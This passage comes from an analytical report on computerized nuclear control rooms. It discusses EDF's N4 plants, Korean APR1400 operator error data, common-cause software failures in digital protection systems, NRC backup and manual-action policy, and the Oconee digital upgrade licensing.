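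Each alarm also has its own sheet, with the likely causes, the consequences, and the commands the operator needs to respond. The software hides alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state and those that only follow from another fault, such as alarms from equipment connected to a failed power supply.

The procedures are interactive flowcharts. The software proposes a command, the operator confirms it, and the software checks the result. Operators can override the flowchart if they have information that the computer lacks, which turns the path on the screen red.

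The accident procedures are based on the state of the plant, like the symptom-based procedures that American plants adopted after 1979. With paper procedures, an operator has to work through the flowchart repeatedly to check whether the plant's state has changed. At an N4 workstation, the operator works through it once, and the software then monitors the same conditions and warns the operator if one changes.

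### Computerized, but hardly more automated

EDF insisted that this was not automatic operation. Tech Monitor reported that shortly before Chooz B started up, its project chief, Jean-Claude Legendre, said the level of automation had hardly changed from earlier plants. Peyrouton and colleagues also describe it as close to that of EDF's previous series. On EDF's older plants, automatic systems protect the reactor and keep it steady, and safety does not depend on any operator action in the first ten minutes after protection starts, but operators start and stop most equipment themselves.

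This description is fair about who controls the pumps and valves but less accurate about who interprets the plant's condition. The software selects which alarms to show, checks the operator's choices and monitors the plant's state during an accident. In a 1999 article for the magazine of ASN, the French nuclear regulator, Peyrouton acknowledged that the computer fully took over some tasks, but only those that were repetitive or required simple logic. Peyrouton and colleagues added that a large part of the operating work had moved to the designers, who decided in advance what each page would contain.

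EDF's arrangement answers one of Bainbridge's objections to automation, since operators who confirm every command keep some practice in running the plant. However, they get less practice in deciding which readings matter, a skill they would need in an event the designers had not foreseen.

### Five hundred simulator trials

EDF judged that a static mock-up would not be enough to test such a new kind of room, so it built a full simulator. Between 1987 and 1996, it ran five test campaigns there, covering normal operation, accidents, night work and the move to the auxiliary panel. According to Peyrouton's article, the campaigns included more than 500 trials of 4 to 24 hours each, and the whole effort took 180 engineer-years. Trained operators ran the simulated plant while technical observers, sometimes joined by ergonomists and doctors, watched. The observers interviewed the operators afterwards.

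EDF's campaigns included 500 trials, compared with twelve in the validation at Olkiluoto 3. But EDF was still developing the interface during the campaigns, so the trials did not all test the finished control room. The simulator also used the physics and automatic controls of an earlier EDF reactor. The trials were a good way to find faults in the screens but much less suitable for estimating how often N4 crews would fail. Peyrouton reported that the interface was easy to learn and that its main new functions worked well, but gave no error counts or response times.

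### What operators liked and what EDF had to correct

EDF continued to study the control rooms after start-up. It carried out four rounds of evaluation at the plants between 1996 and 2001 and further simulator sessions from 2000 to 2002. By then it had more than 20 reactor-years of experience, including commissioning tests.

According to Peyrouton and colleagues, the operators liked the new room very much. The wall display, among the most popular features, helped them at shift changes and in making a first diagnosis, and it let colleagues check the plant's state without interrupting anyone at a workstation. Operators also liked having commands on the alarm sheets, which saved time and made it harder to operate the wrong equipment. Cécile Bardin, an operator at Chooz, told reporters before start-up that the system gave crews an extra check that paper had not provided.

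The same account describes several difficulties:

| Difficulty | EDF's response |
|---|---|
| Too many equipment alarms while the reactor was shut down | More ways to suppress alarms, planned from 2005 |
| Inflexible dialogues, and awkward tools for recording trends | Changes to some dialogues and recording functions, planned from 2005 |
| Trouble forming an overall view of the plant, and seeing how a procedure step served its purpose | New summary pages, added in 2001 |
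| Too many pages to go through at shift changes and in periodic tests | Working groups studied the problem, but the account names no specific remedy |

The third and most serious difficulty is that crews still had trouble putting the whole picture together, even though they liked the wall display, which EDF had installed partly to give them an overall view. An operator can complete each step correctly without knowing where the procedure is leading.

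ASN inspectors found that operators at Civaux were not making the full check of control-room readings that the plant required at the start of every shift. The large number of display pages might have discouraged them, but the inspectors did not say so, and operators can skip a check in any kind of control room.

The paper concludes that experience had validated the design, but EDF was assessing its own project, and the detailed evaluations cited are EDF documents. The account of the faults is credible because EDF had little reason to invent them. The paper is weaker evidence that the control room made operators more reliable, because it gives no error rates for these plants or for the older ones.

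EDF's operators had also used the room in few real emergencies. In one, in May 1998, a pipe that carries cooling water after shutdown leaked at Civaux 1. Peyrouton wrote in 1999 that the incident had revealed weak points in the interfaces between the instruments, the automatic controllers, the monitoring software and the state-based procedures. The article does not describe what the operators saw or did.

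### When the computers were at fault

The software took about 15 years to develop. Nuclear Engineering International reports that after the first deliveries to the plants, between 1993 and 1995, the controllers that gathered the plant's readings sent more data than the designers had expected. EDF had to install more powerful computers and filter the data. The system also ran slowly in some conditions, and too many faults went undetected. These problems were harder to fix, and EDF responded with tighter specifications, stricter acceptance tests and longer intervals between versions.

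The article, written from the owner's side, also states that the fifth version had run at Chooz for five reactor-years without sending a wrong command or causing an event that compromised safety. That was a good record for software with such a difficult start, but five reactor-years is too short to reveal rare faults.

Two other N4 systems did contain errors. ASN's *Le risque d'incendie dans les installations nucléaires* (2000), an issue of the regulator's magazine, reports that EDF had loaded wrong values into the software that protects and monitors the core. When control rods were partly inserted, the software underestimated the power the fuel was producing. The error affected all four reactors. EDF found it only while investigating two automatic shutdowns at Chooz B2, which turned out to have a different cause.

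In the second case, someone had swapped some temperature data during a routine update, which gave the monitoring system incorrect information about the core. Neither error was in the operators' workstations, so neither disproves the claim about their software. But crews at those workstations also rely on the core-monitoring system, and clear screens do not help if its results are wrong. ASN attributed both errors to poor quality control when EDF programmed or updated the values. EDF changes some of these values while the reactors are in service to account for fuel wear, so errors can enter a system that was correct when tested.

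When the clocks went back in October 2023, only one of the two redundant channels in the Chooz B2 control-room system registered the change. The logs then carried inconsistent times, which made it harder to diagnose equipment faults and to test how quickly some devices responded. EDF asked to restart the whole system while the reactor was producing power.

According to IRSN (2023), then the regulator's technical adviser, operators who lose both channels must move to the auxiliary panel and have four hours to restore the system before they start shutting down the reactor. EDF expected the restart to take three and a half hours. It could have shut down the reactor first, but argued that changing the plant's state with a faulty control system carried its own risks. IRSN accepted the plan, partly because EDF promised to keep other work away from the operators during the restart.

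The auxiliary panel made this possible, and EDF needs one because the workstations are not safety equipment. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Computerization a success* notes that the control-room system has no safety classification, whereas the reactor protection system has the highest. But switching to the panel demands a lot of the crew. If three of the four workstations failed during an accident, everyone would have to change to different controls and paper procedures while responding to it.

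### The fire at Chooz in December 2025

The most detailed public evidence of a crew having difficulty with the computerized procedures comes from a fire on 20 December 2025 at the turbine of Chooz B1, in the non-nuclear part of the plant (ASNR, 2025). Inspectors from ASNR, the regulator formed in 2025 by the merger of ASN and IRSN, visited a month later and interviewed six of the people involved. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 20 janvier 2026* (2026) reports what they learned.

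The reactor was near the end of a maintenance outage that had badly overrun. The condenser, which turns the turbine's exhaust steam back into water, lost its vacuum, and the reactor shut down automatically. The crew was at the end of a night shift and had already been coping with several known faults, including a feedwater valve that they had to control by hand. Two operators and the unit supervisor had to work through the state-based procedures while also thinking about the fire.

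The crew mistakenly believed they had very little time to reopen the letdown line, which drains some water from the reactor's primary circuit for treatment. This led them to make unsuitable decisions. They could not find the state-based procedure for reopening the line. They also used a procedure meant for normal operation, as another crew at Chooz had done after a shutdown in January 2023.

Part of the confusion may have come from the software that tracks the crew's place in a procedure. After a different shutdown some days earlier, staff had apparently not completed the module for leaving the state-based procedures. Parts of those procedures reportedly stayed open for days and made the situation during the fire harder to manage.

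Even with the wall display and the extra supervisors, the crew did not correct its understanding of the plant's condition in time. Staff are supposed to avoid disturbing colleagues who are carrying out an emergency procedure, and the inspectors thought they had probably been too reluctant to interrupt. The inspectors also doubted whether the shift manager, who had emergency duties as well, could still follow the procedure closely.

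ASNR asked EDF to examine whether the ergonomics of the computerized procedures had contributed, and in particular why nobody could find the right one. It did not blame the screens, and it also asked about schedule pressure, training, shift handover and tolerance of known faults. A crew with paper procedures might have done no better under the same pressure. Two events at one plant are too few to establish an error rate or to support a comparison with conventional control rooms.

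Even so, the case shows a limit of the design that EDF had praised. The software checks the steps of the procedure the operator has opened, but this did not keep either crew from using an unsuitable procedure. The crew's mistaken view of the situation also resembles the trouble with the overall picture that EDF reported two decades earlier, although ASNR does not make that connection.

Computer records did help establish the sequence of events afterwards. Data that EDF extracted shortly before the inspection showed that the outgoing crew had reopened the letdown line before the incoming crew changed course. This contradicted the timeline EDF had already sent to ASNR. Peyrouton had predicted in 1999 that such records would allow closer analysis of incidents.

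### Licensed Korean operators on a simulator

The APR1400 control room resembles the French one. Operators sit at computer workstations with soft controls and computerized procedures, facing a large display panel. A separate safety console has discrete controls for use if the workstations fail. Shin-Kori 3 was the first plant with this control room, followed by Shin-Kori 4.

The best Korean data come from regular simulator training sessions for these two units, held between January 2017 and June 2019. Researchers collected 44,585 data points from video, records of the operators' clicks and screen changes, and the simulator's own log of the plant. Kim and Park of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and Presley of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, summarized the results in 2021 in *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis*.

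Operators' work was divided into small tasks taken from the written procedures, such as reading a value or starting a pump. An operator's departure from the procedure counted as an error only if it led to a wrong operation of equipment, a wrong change of procedure step or a wrong message to someone outside the control room.

| Task | Error rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a procedure step | 0.08% | 1 in 1,300 |
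| Detecting and monitoring plant information | 0.12% | 1 in 840 |
| Operating a simple control, such as a switch with fixed positions | 0.54% | 1 in 190 |
| Moving to a different step in the procedure | 2.2% | 1 in 46 |
| Operating a control that needs continual adjustment | 3.4% | 1 in 29 |

The monitoring figure is a count of 27 errors in 22,792 attempts. The others are the researchers' base estimates, which factors such as an unclear label can raise. Small rates add up over a long procedure. If errors were independent, a crew that operated 20 simple controls would have about a 10 percent chance of making at least one mistake.

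Operators made far more errors when moving between steps, where they have to judge which branch of the procedure applies, than when entering the next step. The wording of the procedure also mattered a great deal, and Kim and colleagues believe operators with computerized procedures relied on it more heavily. EDF saw the software's guidance as protection against misreading a step, but in Korea it may also have made operators more dependent on whoever wrote the step.

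The researchers found no case of an operator skipping a required check in the monitoring tasks, probably in part because operators must click on every instruction they complete. The method also defines the tasks from the procedure, so the figures would not normally include a failure to notice a drifting gauge that no procedure mentioned. The keyhole effect makes such changes easy to miss.

### No errors from finding the wrong screen

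Based on earlier research, Kim and colleagues expected operators to make mistakes while searching through screens, but they found none that affected the plant. They offer three explanations. Their definition of an error excluded opening the wrong page and quickly going back. Many of the earlier studies used students, while these operators knew the system well. And operators can reach any APR1400 screen from the main one in one or two steps.

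The last two are encouraging, because a designer can copy the shallow menus and an owner can pay for the training. The first is a reason for caution, because searching for a page still takes time and attention, which these figures do not measure. Moreover, the crew at Chooz had trouble finding a procedure rather than a pump or a valve, and they were searching after a fire and a shutdown at the end of a night shift. The Korean training sessions included additional equipment failures, but probably little of that pressure.

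The researchers also saw fewer recoveries from errors than they expected. Most recordings lasted between 3 and 40 minutes, and most errors came early in an emergency, when operators were constantly receiving new tasks. Operators who recovered did so mainly because of an instrument reading or their own knowledge. In a real plant, a safety adviser or a new shift might also notice an error, so the data do not show how many errors a crew would eventually catch. A shift change is not a dependable remedy, however. The incoming crew at Chooz did change course, but ASNR thought that the handover itself had contributed to the event.

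### Slower diagnosis than in analog rooms

Kim and colleagues directly compare the APR1400's digital control room with analog ones on only one measure, the time from reactor shutdown to the end of the diagnostic procedure. The digital times come from 36 simulator records of six kinds of accident, including a steam generator tube rupture and a loss of all feedwater. The analog times come from an older database of simulated emergencies.

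| Diagnosis time | APR1400 | Analog rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2 min | 5.8 min |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 min | 3.1 min |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Diagnosis took about 41 percent longer in the digital room. The researchers attributed this to the clicking, which keeps operators from skipping steps but takes time. Teams using COPMA-II were also slower than those using paper, although that study measured the time to start responding rather than the time to diagnose.

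The researchers also conclude that the clicking made crews more alike, because the spread of their times relative to the mean fell by a third. This is less convincing, because the standard deviation itself fell by only about 6 percent and most of the relative fall came from the higher mean. If the software had simply added about two and a half minutes to every crew's time, the results would look much the same.

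Averages also don't show how long the slowest crews take, and those crews matter most for safety. The curve that the researchers fitted to the APR1400 times implies that about one crew in twenty would need more than 13 minutes for diagnosis. In the feed-and-bleed example, if the 22 minutes began when the reactor shut down, such a crew would have less than nine minutes left to act. Designers can allow for this if they know about it, but diagnosis times taken from an analog plant will be too optimistic.

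The two sets of records also come from different control rooms and databases, so the clicking may not explain the whole gap. The paper does not report whether the slower crews diagnosed the accident more accurately, which would be the best reason to accept the delay.

Kim and colleagues think operators gather information better in the digital room than in analog ones, but their paper gives no analog error rate for comparison. Many of the 22,792 monitoring attempts also come from the same crews and sessions, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would be.

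Because all these records come from simulators, they cannot show what the operators of Shin-Kori 3 and 4 have learned in service, or what designers changed in later units as a result. In 2021 Kim and colleagues still described operating experience with the APR1400 as relatively small, and called for more data as that experience grew.

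## Operators as the backup when digital safety systems fail together

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling without waiting for anyone to diagnose the fault. New designs typically have four independent channels for this, so the others still work if one breaks down. But if all four run the same program, one error in it can disable them all. The operators may then have to do the system's work by hand, and the slow diagnosis seen in Korean simulators becomes a safety problem.

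### Why extra channels do not help

Redundancy works well against random breakdowns, such as a failed power supply, because these rarely affect several channels at once. Suppose that each of four channels fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others, and that any two can shut down the reactor. The system fails only if at least three channels fail together, which happens about four times in a billion demands. Now suppose that one in a hundred of those channel failures comes from a software error that all four share. The system then fails about once in 100,000 demands, 2,500 times as often, and adding a fifth channel with the same software would not help.

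A software error that leads to such a common-cause failure can go unnoticed for years because it matters only in certain plant conditions. All the channels monitor the same plant, so they encounter those conditions at about the same time. Extra channels also would not have detected the wrong core-protection values that EDF loaded at its N4 reactors if EDF had loaded the same values into those channels.

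The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) also warns about hidden links between channels, such as a shared network. Testing could in principle rule out a shared error, but only if it covered every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 combinations, and one with forty has about a trillion, without counting the orders in which they could occur. Only very simple devices can therefore be tested this fully.

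A common-cause failure can stop the system from acting or make it act when it shouldn't. A partial failure may be worse than a total one. If emergency cooling starts on only one channel but the screens show that it has started fully, the crew may take longer to notice the failure than if nothing had started. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the crew there in much the same way.

### Building the backup differently

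Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, several layers of protection that would all have to fail before the public was harmed. Diversity means building those layers differently, so that one error cannot defeat them all. For example, a designer can use one type of digital system in two channels and an unrelated type in the other two. The NRC's *Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Issues* (2007) accepted this arrangement without further backup, provided analysis showed that the two types shared no weakness.

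Another solution is a separate automatic system that monitors a few readings and duplicates only the main system's most urgent actions. It can be digital or use hardwired circuits, which run no software. Hardwired circuits are easier to test fully but can perform only simple functions. American rules already require separate equipment for cases where the main system fails to shut down the reactor. A plant can count this equipment as its backup if the error that disables the main system could not also disable it.

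It is hard to say how much diversity is enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 report *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* found no consensus among countries on whether the backup may itself be programmable or how high a safety grade it needs. The NRC has a method for scoring diversity but tells its reviewers not to rely on the score alone because nobody has benchmarked the method.

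Two different programs can also share a mistaken specification. If designers programmed both to stop emergency injection whenever the pressurizer was full, both would repeat the mistake operators made at Three Mile Island.

The remaining option is for the operators to act. This usually needs less new equipment, but the applicant must show that the operators would know what to do and have time to do it.

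### From the 1993 policy to the 2023 decision

American regulators worried about common-cause failures before plants had digital protection. In 1969, the NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. In 1993, NRC staff proposed the policy on digital systems in a paper, SECY-93-087, and the commissioners approved a modified version.

The four-point policy required applicants to assess their defences against common-cause failure and to analyse such a failure together with each accident in the plant's safety report. If the failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that would serve instead. They also had to equip the main control room with independent displays and controls for the most important safety functions.

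The commissioners considered these failures too unlikely to count among the events a plant must be designed to withstand. Applicants could therefore analyse them using realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions, and the backup did not have to be safety-grade equipment.

Under this policy, an applicant needed a diverse means for an important safety system even if the failure would add little to the plant's overall risk. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076), Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to let applicants show instead that the failure was not a significant risk, or that other design measures dealt with it adequately.

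Nobody can calculate with confidence how likely a shared software error is. Dorman acknowledged this and said that staff would expect applicants to use a cautious upper value. For the most important systems, staff would not accept calculations that assumed better design made the error less likely. This restriction was sensible because applicants could otherwise have based their case on the number that reviewers were least able to check.

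Dorman wanted to keep the requirement for independent displays and controls, because without them a crew could not operate the critical safety functions after the digital system failed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wanted that requirement to also depend on risk. Dorman preferred to handle any departures through case-by-case exemptions.

The commissioners approved the paper on 25 May 2023 but edited the policy. Applicants may now propose a different approach to displays and controls if the plant's design is comparably safe. NRC reviewers apply the policy through Branch Technical Position 7-19. The current version, Revision 9 from May 2024, states that the independent displays and controls do not have to be hardwired.

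### What an applicant must show to credit an operator

Crediting a manual action means relying on it in the safety analysis. Operators then need displays that the software error could not affect. In its 2007 guidance, the NRC wanted these displays to show that a safety function was needed, that the automatic system had not performed it, and that the manual action had worked. The controls must also bypass the failed equipment. A soft control that sends its command through the protection computers would fail with them, so the operator's command has to enter the circuit downstream of those computers.

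The NRC's 2016 review chapter on human factors sets out the remaining conditions for relying on operator action. A written procedure must direct the action, and the smallest crew allowed on shift must be able to perform it unless the applicant can show that extra staff would arrive in time. The plant must train its operators and monitor their performance for as long as the safety analysis relies on them. It must also prevent accidental changes to the relevant step when it revises its procedures.

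At an existing plant, every crew then performs the action on a simulator as part of the integrated system validation. The trials include a range of common-cause failures and failed displays. The crews' average time must not exceed the applicant's estimate, and each crew must finish within the time available with the required margin. If they cannot, the applicant must change the design or operating strategy and should consider automating the action.

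### The 30-minute benchmark

Under the simpler rule in the 2007 guidance, operators could serve as the backup, subject to a human factors analysis, if the plant could do without the protective action for at least 30 minutes. If it needed the action sooner, the backup had to be automatic. The NRC argued that the rule would give operators time to assess the situation and would simplify both design and review. It also noted that people fail more often than digital equipment, and doubted that existing emergency procedures covered the full range of common-cause failures.

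An industry white paper, which the NRC (2008) released with its staff's comments, recommended comparing the time operators needed with the time available. It noted that plants already relied on faster actions; some counted on operators to start emergency feedwater within 15 minutes of a break in a high-energy pipe. This is a reasonable argument against a fixed limit, but approval of those actions assumed that the operators' usual instruments were working. The white paper said applicants would still have to show either that these instruments would survive the common-cause failure or that the alternatives were adequate. NRC staff asked whether the industry's 15 and 30 minutes started with the event or with its first indication.

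The NRC has since closed the 2007 document and, according to its page *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, moved its content into Revision 6 of the branch position. Revision 9's criteria for manual actions have no 30-minute limit and require only that operators can act soon enough to be effective.

The 2016 chapter keeps the 30-minute figure but applies it to the difference between the time available and the time required. If the difference is less than 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely, and applicants should check their early estimates by at least two methods. For example, an action that takes 15 minutes when operators have 40 would have met the old benchmark, but it now calls for closer review because the difference is only 25 minutes.

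### The time test

The test itself is a subtraction:

Time left = time available − (time to detect + diagnose + decide + act)

The time available ends when the plant reaches a safety limit. As in the feed-and-bleed example, the time left must be at least as long as the required margin. One margin the NRC accepts is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible error.

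In a hypothetical leak at an APR1400, a diverse system shuts down the reactor, but a software error prevents emergency injection from starting. In this example, the crew has 20 minutes from shutdown to start injection, needs 5 of those minutes to decide, reach the backup switches and act, and must have a margin of 5 minutes.

For diagnosis, the example borrows the mean of 8.2 minutes and standard deviation of 2.9 from the Korean simulator records. Those times start at reactor shutdown, so they already include detection. The average crew has 20 − (8.2 + 5) = 6.8 minutes left and passes. Slower crews do not:

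| Crew | Diagnosis | Total time required | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.2 min | 13.2 min | 6.8 min |
| One standard deviation slower | 11.1 min | 16.1 min | 3.9 min |
| Two standard deviations slower | 14.0 min | 19.0 min | 1.0 min |

To keep the full margin, a crew must finish its diagnosis within 10 minutes. If diagnosis times follow a bell curve, about 27 percent of crews would take longer than that, and about 1 percent would take more than 15 minutes, so the plant would reach the safety limit before they could act.

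A lognormal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a longer tail of slow crews and gives 23 percent and nearly 3 percent. The Korean data contain only 36 diagnosis times, too few to show which curve better describes the slowest crews.

### Why the diagnosis times are optimistic

The Korean crews had a working digital interface, whereas the crew in the example must also notice that the protection system has failed, decide which displays to believe, and switch to controls they seldom use. In their comments on the white paper, NRC staff wanted extra time for recognizing the common-cause failure and for losing the computerized procedures. They also rejected the idea of instantaneous diagnosis, because an accident combined with such a failure would set off a cascade of alarms.

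If these difficulties added four minutes to the average diagnosis and left the standard deviation unchanged, the average crew would have only 2.8 minutes left, less than the required margin. About one crew in six would reach the safety limit before acting, up from one in a hundred. An applicant would have to measure the actual delay by making the interface fail during simulator trials.

The delay might be shorter at an APR1400, because its designers expected the ordinary information screens to keep working if the protection software failed. It could be much longer if the fault also disabled the workstations, since the crew would have to move to the safety console and use paper procedures.

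To save time, the white paper suggested an alarm from unaffected equipment that would sound only if the backup system had acted and the main one had not. Operators would learn to respond by going straight to a procedure for restoring the safety functions. The paper assumed diagnosis would take about as long as a single operator action, for which it allowed one minute. That would leave 14 minutes in the example.

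The one-minute estimate cannot be compared directly with the Korean average because it covers only the time to enter a procedure, not to complete a diagnosis. The alarm is still a good idea, and it suits symptom-based procedures because neither requires a correct diagnosis. But it works best when the main system fails completely. If that system started some of the equipment and reported success, the alarm might never sound.

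### Are people a good backup?

Operators can be a useful backup even though, as the NRC points out, people fail more often than digital equipment. If operators failed to act in one common-cause failure out of ten, they would still prevent 90 percent of the resulting accidents. They do not run the faulty program, and they may find a solution that the designers never considered. They can also correct one another. Nuclear Engineering International reports that during simulated APR1400 emergencies, other operators sometimes caught a supervisor's mistaken diagnosis.

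But operators know the plant's condition only through its instruments. If a software error also corrupts their displays, the crew and the computers may fail for the same reason, and the 90 percent figure no longer holds. Operators are a diverse barrier only if their information doesn't depend on the same software. The part of the 2023 policy that allows alternatives to independent displays and controls therefore deserves particular caution, especially if the same plant also relies on manual action.

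Bainbridge's objection also applies because a crew might never face a common-cause failure of the protection system and would have to learn to handle one on a simulator. Instructors can rehearse only the failures they think of, and the NRC warned in 2007 that specific failures may be extremely hard to anticipate. When one occurs, the crew has to take over when the plant is changing fastest and the usual controls may not respond.

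Automatic backups have drawbacks too, and adding them can create new ways for the plant to fail. They can start equipment when it isn't needed, and they require testing and maintenance. If the backup and the main system control the same valve, designers must decide which command takes priority.

Operators make a good backup when the event develops slowly and an independent reading points to one simple action. An automatic system is better when the crew has only a few minutes or the symptoms are likely to conflict. In the leak example, I would not rely on operators unless even the slowest crew had time to spare in trials where the protection software had failed.

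### Backups at the APR1400 and Olkiluoto 3

The APR1400 combines automatic and manual backups. Its diverse protection system shuts down the reactor if pressure in the pressurizer or containment building is too high, and starts auxiliary feedwater if water levels in the steam generators are too low. For other emergency systems, such as safety injection, operators have hardwired switches on the control room's safety console. These switches send commands to the equipment through simple logic circuits downstream of the computers that might have failed. A separate display receives sensor signals before they enter those computers.

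Shin, Chung and Song (2003), in *Advanced MMIS design characteristics of APR1400*, call these "Position-4" switches, after the fourth point of the 1993 policy. The designers assessed 28 accidents combined with a failure of the protection software and used computer models to analyse nine of them in more detail. They concluded that the remaining equipment was adequate, but they also relied on operators to limit the short-term effects and carry out the recovery. Shin and colleagues do not report how much time the designers allowed for these actions.

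The safety console also has soft controls for use if all the workstations fail. These depend on the protection system's software, so they would not work if that software failed. Operators therefore need to know which kind of failure has occurred before they choose a control, or they need a procedure that sends them to the hardwired switches in either case.

Olkiluoto 3's partly analog conventional backup panel lets the crew monitor and control the plant after losing their screens. The APR1400's hardwired switches, by contrast, are specifically for bypassing failed protection computers. Olkiluoto 3 probably has other defences against common-cause failure besides the panel, since the IAEA includes both reactors among its examples of diverse actuation systems.

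One success criterion in the Olkiluoto 3 validation was that crews manage without this panel, and Leitner and Miller describe no trial that required crews to use it. That is a reasonable goal while the screens work. To learn whether crews could manage without the screens, testers would have to disable them during a simulated emergency and time the crews at the panel.

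## Why digital safety systems took so long to license

In February 2005, Duke Energy asked the NRC for permission to replace the analog protection systems at Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina. The NRC approved the request in January 2010. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, which was designed with digital safety systems from the start, was due to produce power in 2009 but did not begin regular production until April 2023.

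The recorded disputes at both plants were mainly about software quality, separation between channels and the danger of a common-cause failure. Human factors reviews were not the main subject of these disputes, although they involve a lot of analysis and testing.

### Changes that need no permission

Under 10 CFR 50.59, American owners can make many changes to a plant without asking the NRC first. They must compare each change with the plant's safety report, which describes the plant and analyses its possible accidents. They need approval if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction, or if it could lead to a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result from those in the report. They also need approval to change the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and test requirements in the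 licence.

Duke used two licensing routes for its digital upgrades at Oconee. POWER Magazine reports that Duke could upgrade control systems that were not safety equipment without changing the licence, but the protection systems needed NRC review. Duke began replacing the non-safety systems in 1998 and finished the main turbine controls in 2004.

The rule is hard to apply to software because nobody can easily say how likely a shared error is. In November 2002, the NRC endorsed an industry guideline on the subject in Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22. Inspectors later found that owners carried out and documented their evaluations inconsistently. According to NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, the agency issued a supplement to the summary after more than three years of work with the industry and over 50 public meetings.

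In that supplement, the NRC (2018) explained how an owner could use a "qualitative assessment" instead of a calculated probability. The owner considers the device's design, the quality of its development and its track record. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so a simple device that the owner can test thoroughly may need less of a track record. The owner then judges whether failure is much less likely than the single failures in the safety report, and about as likely as hazards the report leaves out, such as calibration errors that affect several channels. If so, the evaluation does not have to consider the failure's effects.

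This approach relies heavily on judgement, and the NRC limited its scope. The supplement was "not directed toward" replacements of the protection systems or their internal logic, because such replacements would probably involve additional considerations. Many owners took this to mean they could not replace a protection system without prior approval.

### The first attempt at Oconee

Areva supplied Oconee with Teleperm XS, a digital platform that the NRC had already accepted in May 2000 as a basis for licence applications. Duke sent the NRC its assessment of common-cause failure in March 2003, almost two years before it applied.

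| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2005 | Duke submits its first application |
| 12 May 2006 | The NRC issues its evaluation of the common-cause failure assessment |
| 18 May 2006 | The NRC withdraws that evaluation |
| 22 June 2006 | Duke withdraws the application |
| 31 January 2008 | Duke submits a new application |
| 24 April 2008 | The NRC accepts it for review |
| September 2009 | NRC staff finish the technical review |
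| 28 January 2010 | The NRC approves the upgrade |
| April–May 2011 | Duke installs the system on Unit 1 |

The first review lasted 16 months and the second 24. The NRC had no application to review during the 19 months between them, about a third of the five years.

The NRC's official notice, *Duke Power Company LLC, Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2006), records the withdrawal but gives no reason for it. Others disagree about who was to blame. H. M. Hashemian, who founded an instrumentation company, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that Areva was still designing the software and hardware specific to Oconee, while the NRC wanted to review final documents. After visiting Areva and the plant, 李 (2010), an engineer at Taiwan Power, put more of the blame on the NRC's inexperience in *美國 Oconee 核能電廠安全儀控系統數位化更新經驗*. 李 lists several unsettled questions, including how independent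 the channels' communications had to be, what manual backup the design needed, and how Areva should develop the software.

Both accounts could be right. A regulator that has never reviewed such a system will want to see the finished design, but a vendor has good reason not to finish it before knowing what the regulator will accept. In slides for the NRC, Duke Energy pointed out that existing guidance assumed all the design documents would be ready when the owner applied. Duke planned to supply the factory test results later, along with the training, operating and maintenance documents.

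The NRC's handling of common-cause failure probably added to the delay. The agency withdrew its evaluation in May 2006. In *NRC Withdrawal of the Safety Evaluation for the Oconee's Defense-in-Depth & Diversity*, Hamilton (2006), a Duke vice president, wrote to confirm that NRC managers had told Duke by telephone that the reasons were purely administrative and that they did not intend to review the assessment again. Yet in March 2008, NRC staff listed common-cause failure among the gaps in the second application.

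### What the NRC asked the second time

In January 2007, the NRC set up six working groups to settle the disputed questions. Most of their guidance was ready when Duke applied again, but Oconee was the first project reviewed under it. NRC staff asked 128 questions in two rounds, 35 of them about cybersecurity. According to 李, Duke delivered 158 documents totaling 29,695 pages, and the NRC's five audits found problems with the documentation but none with the technology.

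Much of the effort went into independence between channels. A channel that has to wait for a message from another channel, or that accepts a corrupted one, could fail along with that other channel. The new guidance had 20 criteria for communication between channels, and the Oconee system met 17 of them.

One of the unmet criteria was that a safety channel should accept outside information only if it helps the channel perform its safety function. Oconee's channels compared one another's sensor readings and also exchanged data with a maintenance computer that was not safety equipment. NRC staff read the code, asked for an analysis of communication failures, and required tests of different scenarios. They accepted the design because it met the underlying engineering standard. They thought Areva had prolonged the review by leaving details out of the application.

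Meeting another criterion, independence, depended on people. Turning a key allowed the maintenance computer to change how a safety channel was running. The NRC accepted this because Duke promised to control it through administrative rules and operating procedures, which gave plant staff another procedure to follow correctly.

Areva had a simulation tool, SIVAT, for finding software errors during development. In August 2008, the NRC decided that it had to review SIVAT separately before Duke could rely on the tool's results. To keep the review within two years, Duke dropped SIVAT from the application and instead tested the software for all three reactors at the factory. The tests lasted seven weeks and produced 56 deficiency reports, three of which concerned software errors.

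Those three errors support the NRC's insistence on testing the actual system. But SIVAT, the simulation tool Duke gave up, might have found them earlier, when they were easier to correct. The NRC wanted evidence that SIVAT itself worked and could not harm the safety system, though it did not doubt that simulation was useful.

Hashemian concluded that the review was slow mainly because Duke and Areva had departed from long-established NRC guidance without giving enough information about their alternatives. 李 also describes Areva's omissions but gives more weight to changes of reviewers and poor coordination between NRC offices. 李 visited the supplier and its customer, so the report probably reflects their view of the regulator.

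### Human factors at Oconee

*Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (Nuclear News, 2011) lists the NRC's areas of concern for the second application, and human factors is not among them. One of the six working groups covered the subject, but it issued its guidance in September 2007, more than four months before Duke applied. The NRC's safety evaluation included a section on the human-machine interface, but nothing in these accounts suggests that human factors delayed the approval.

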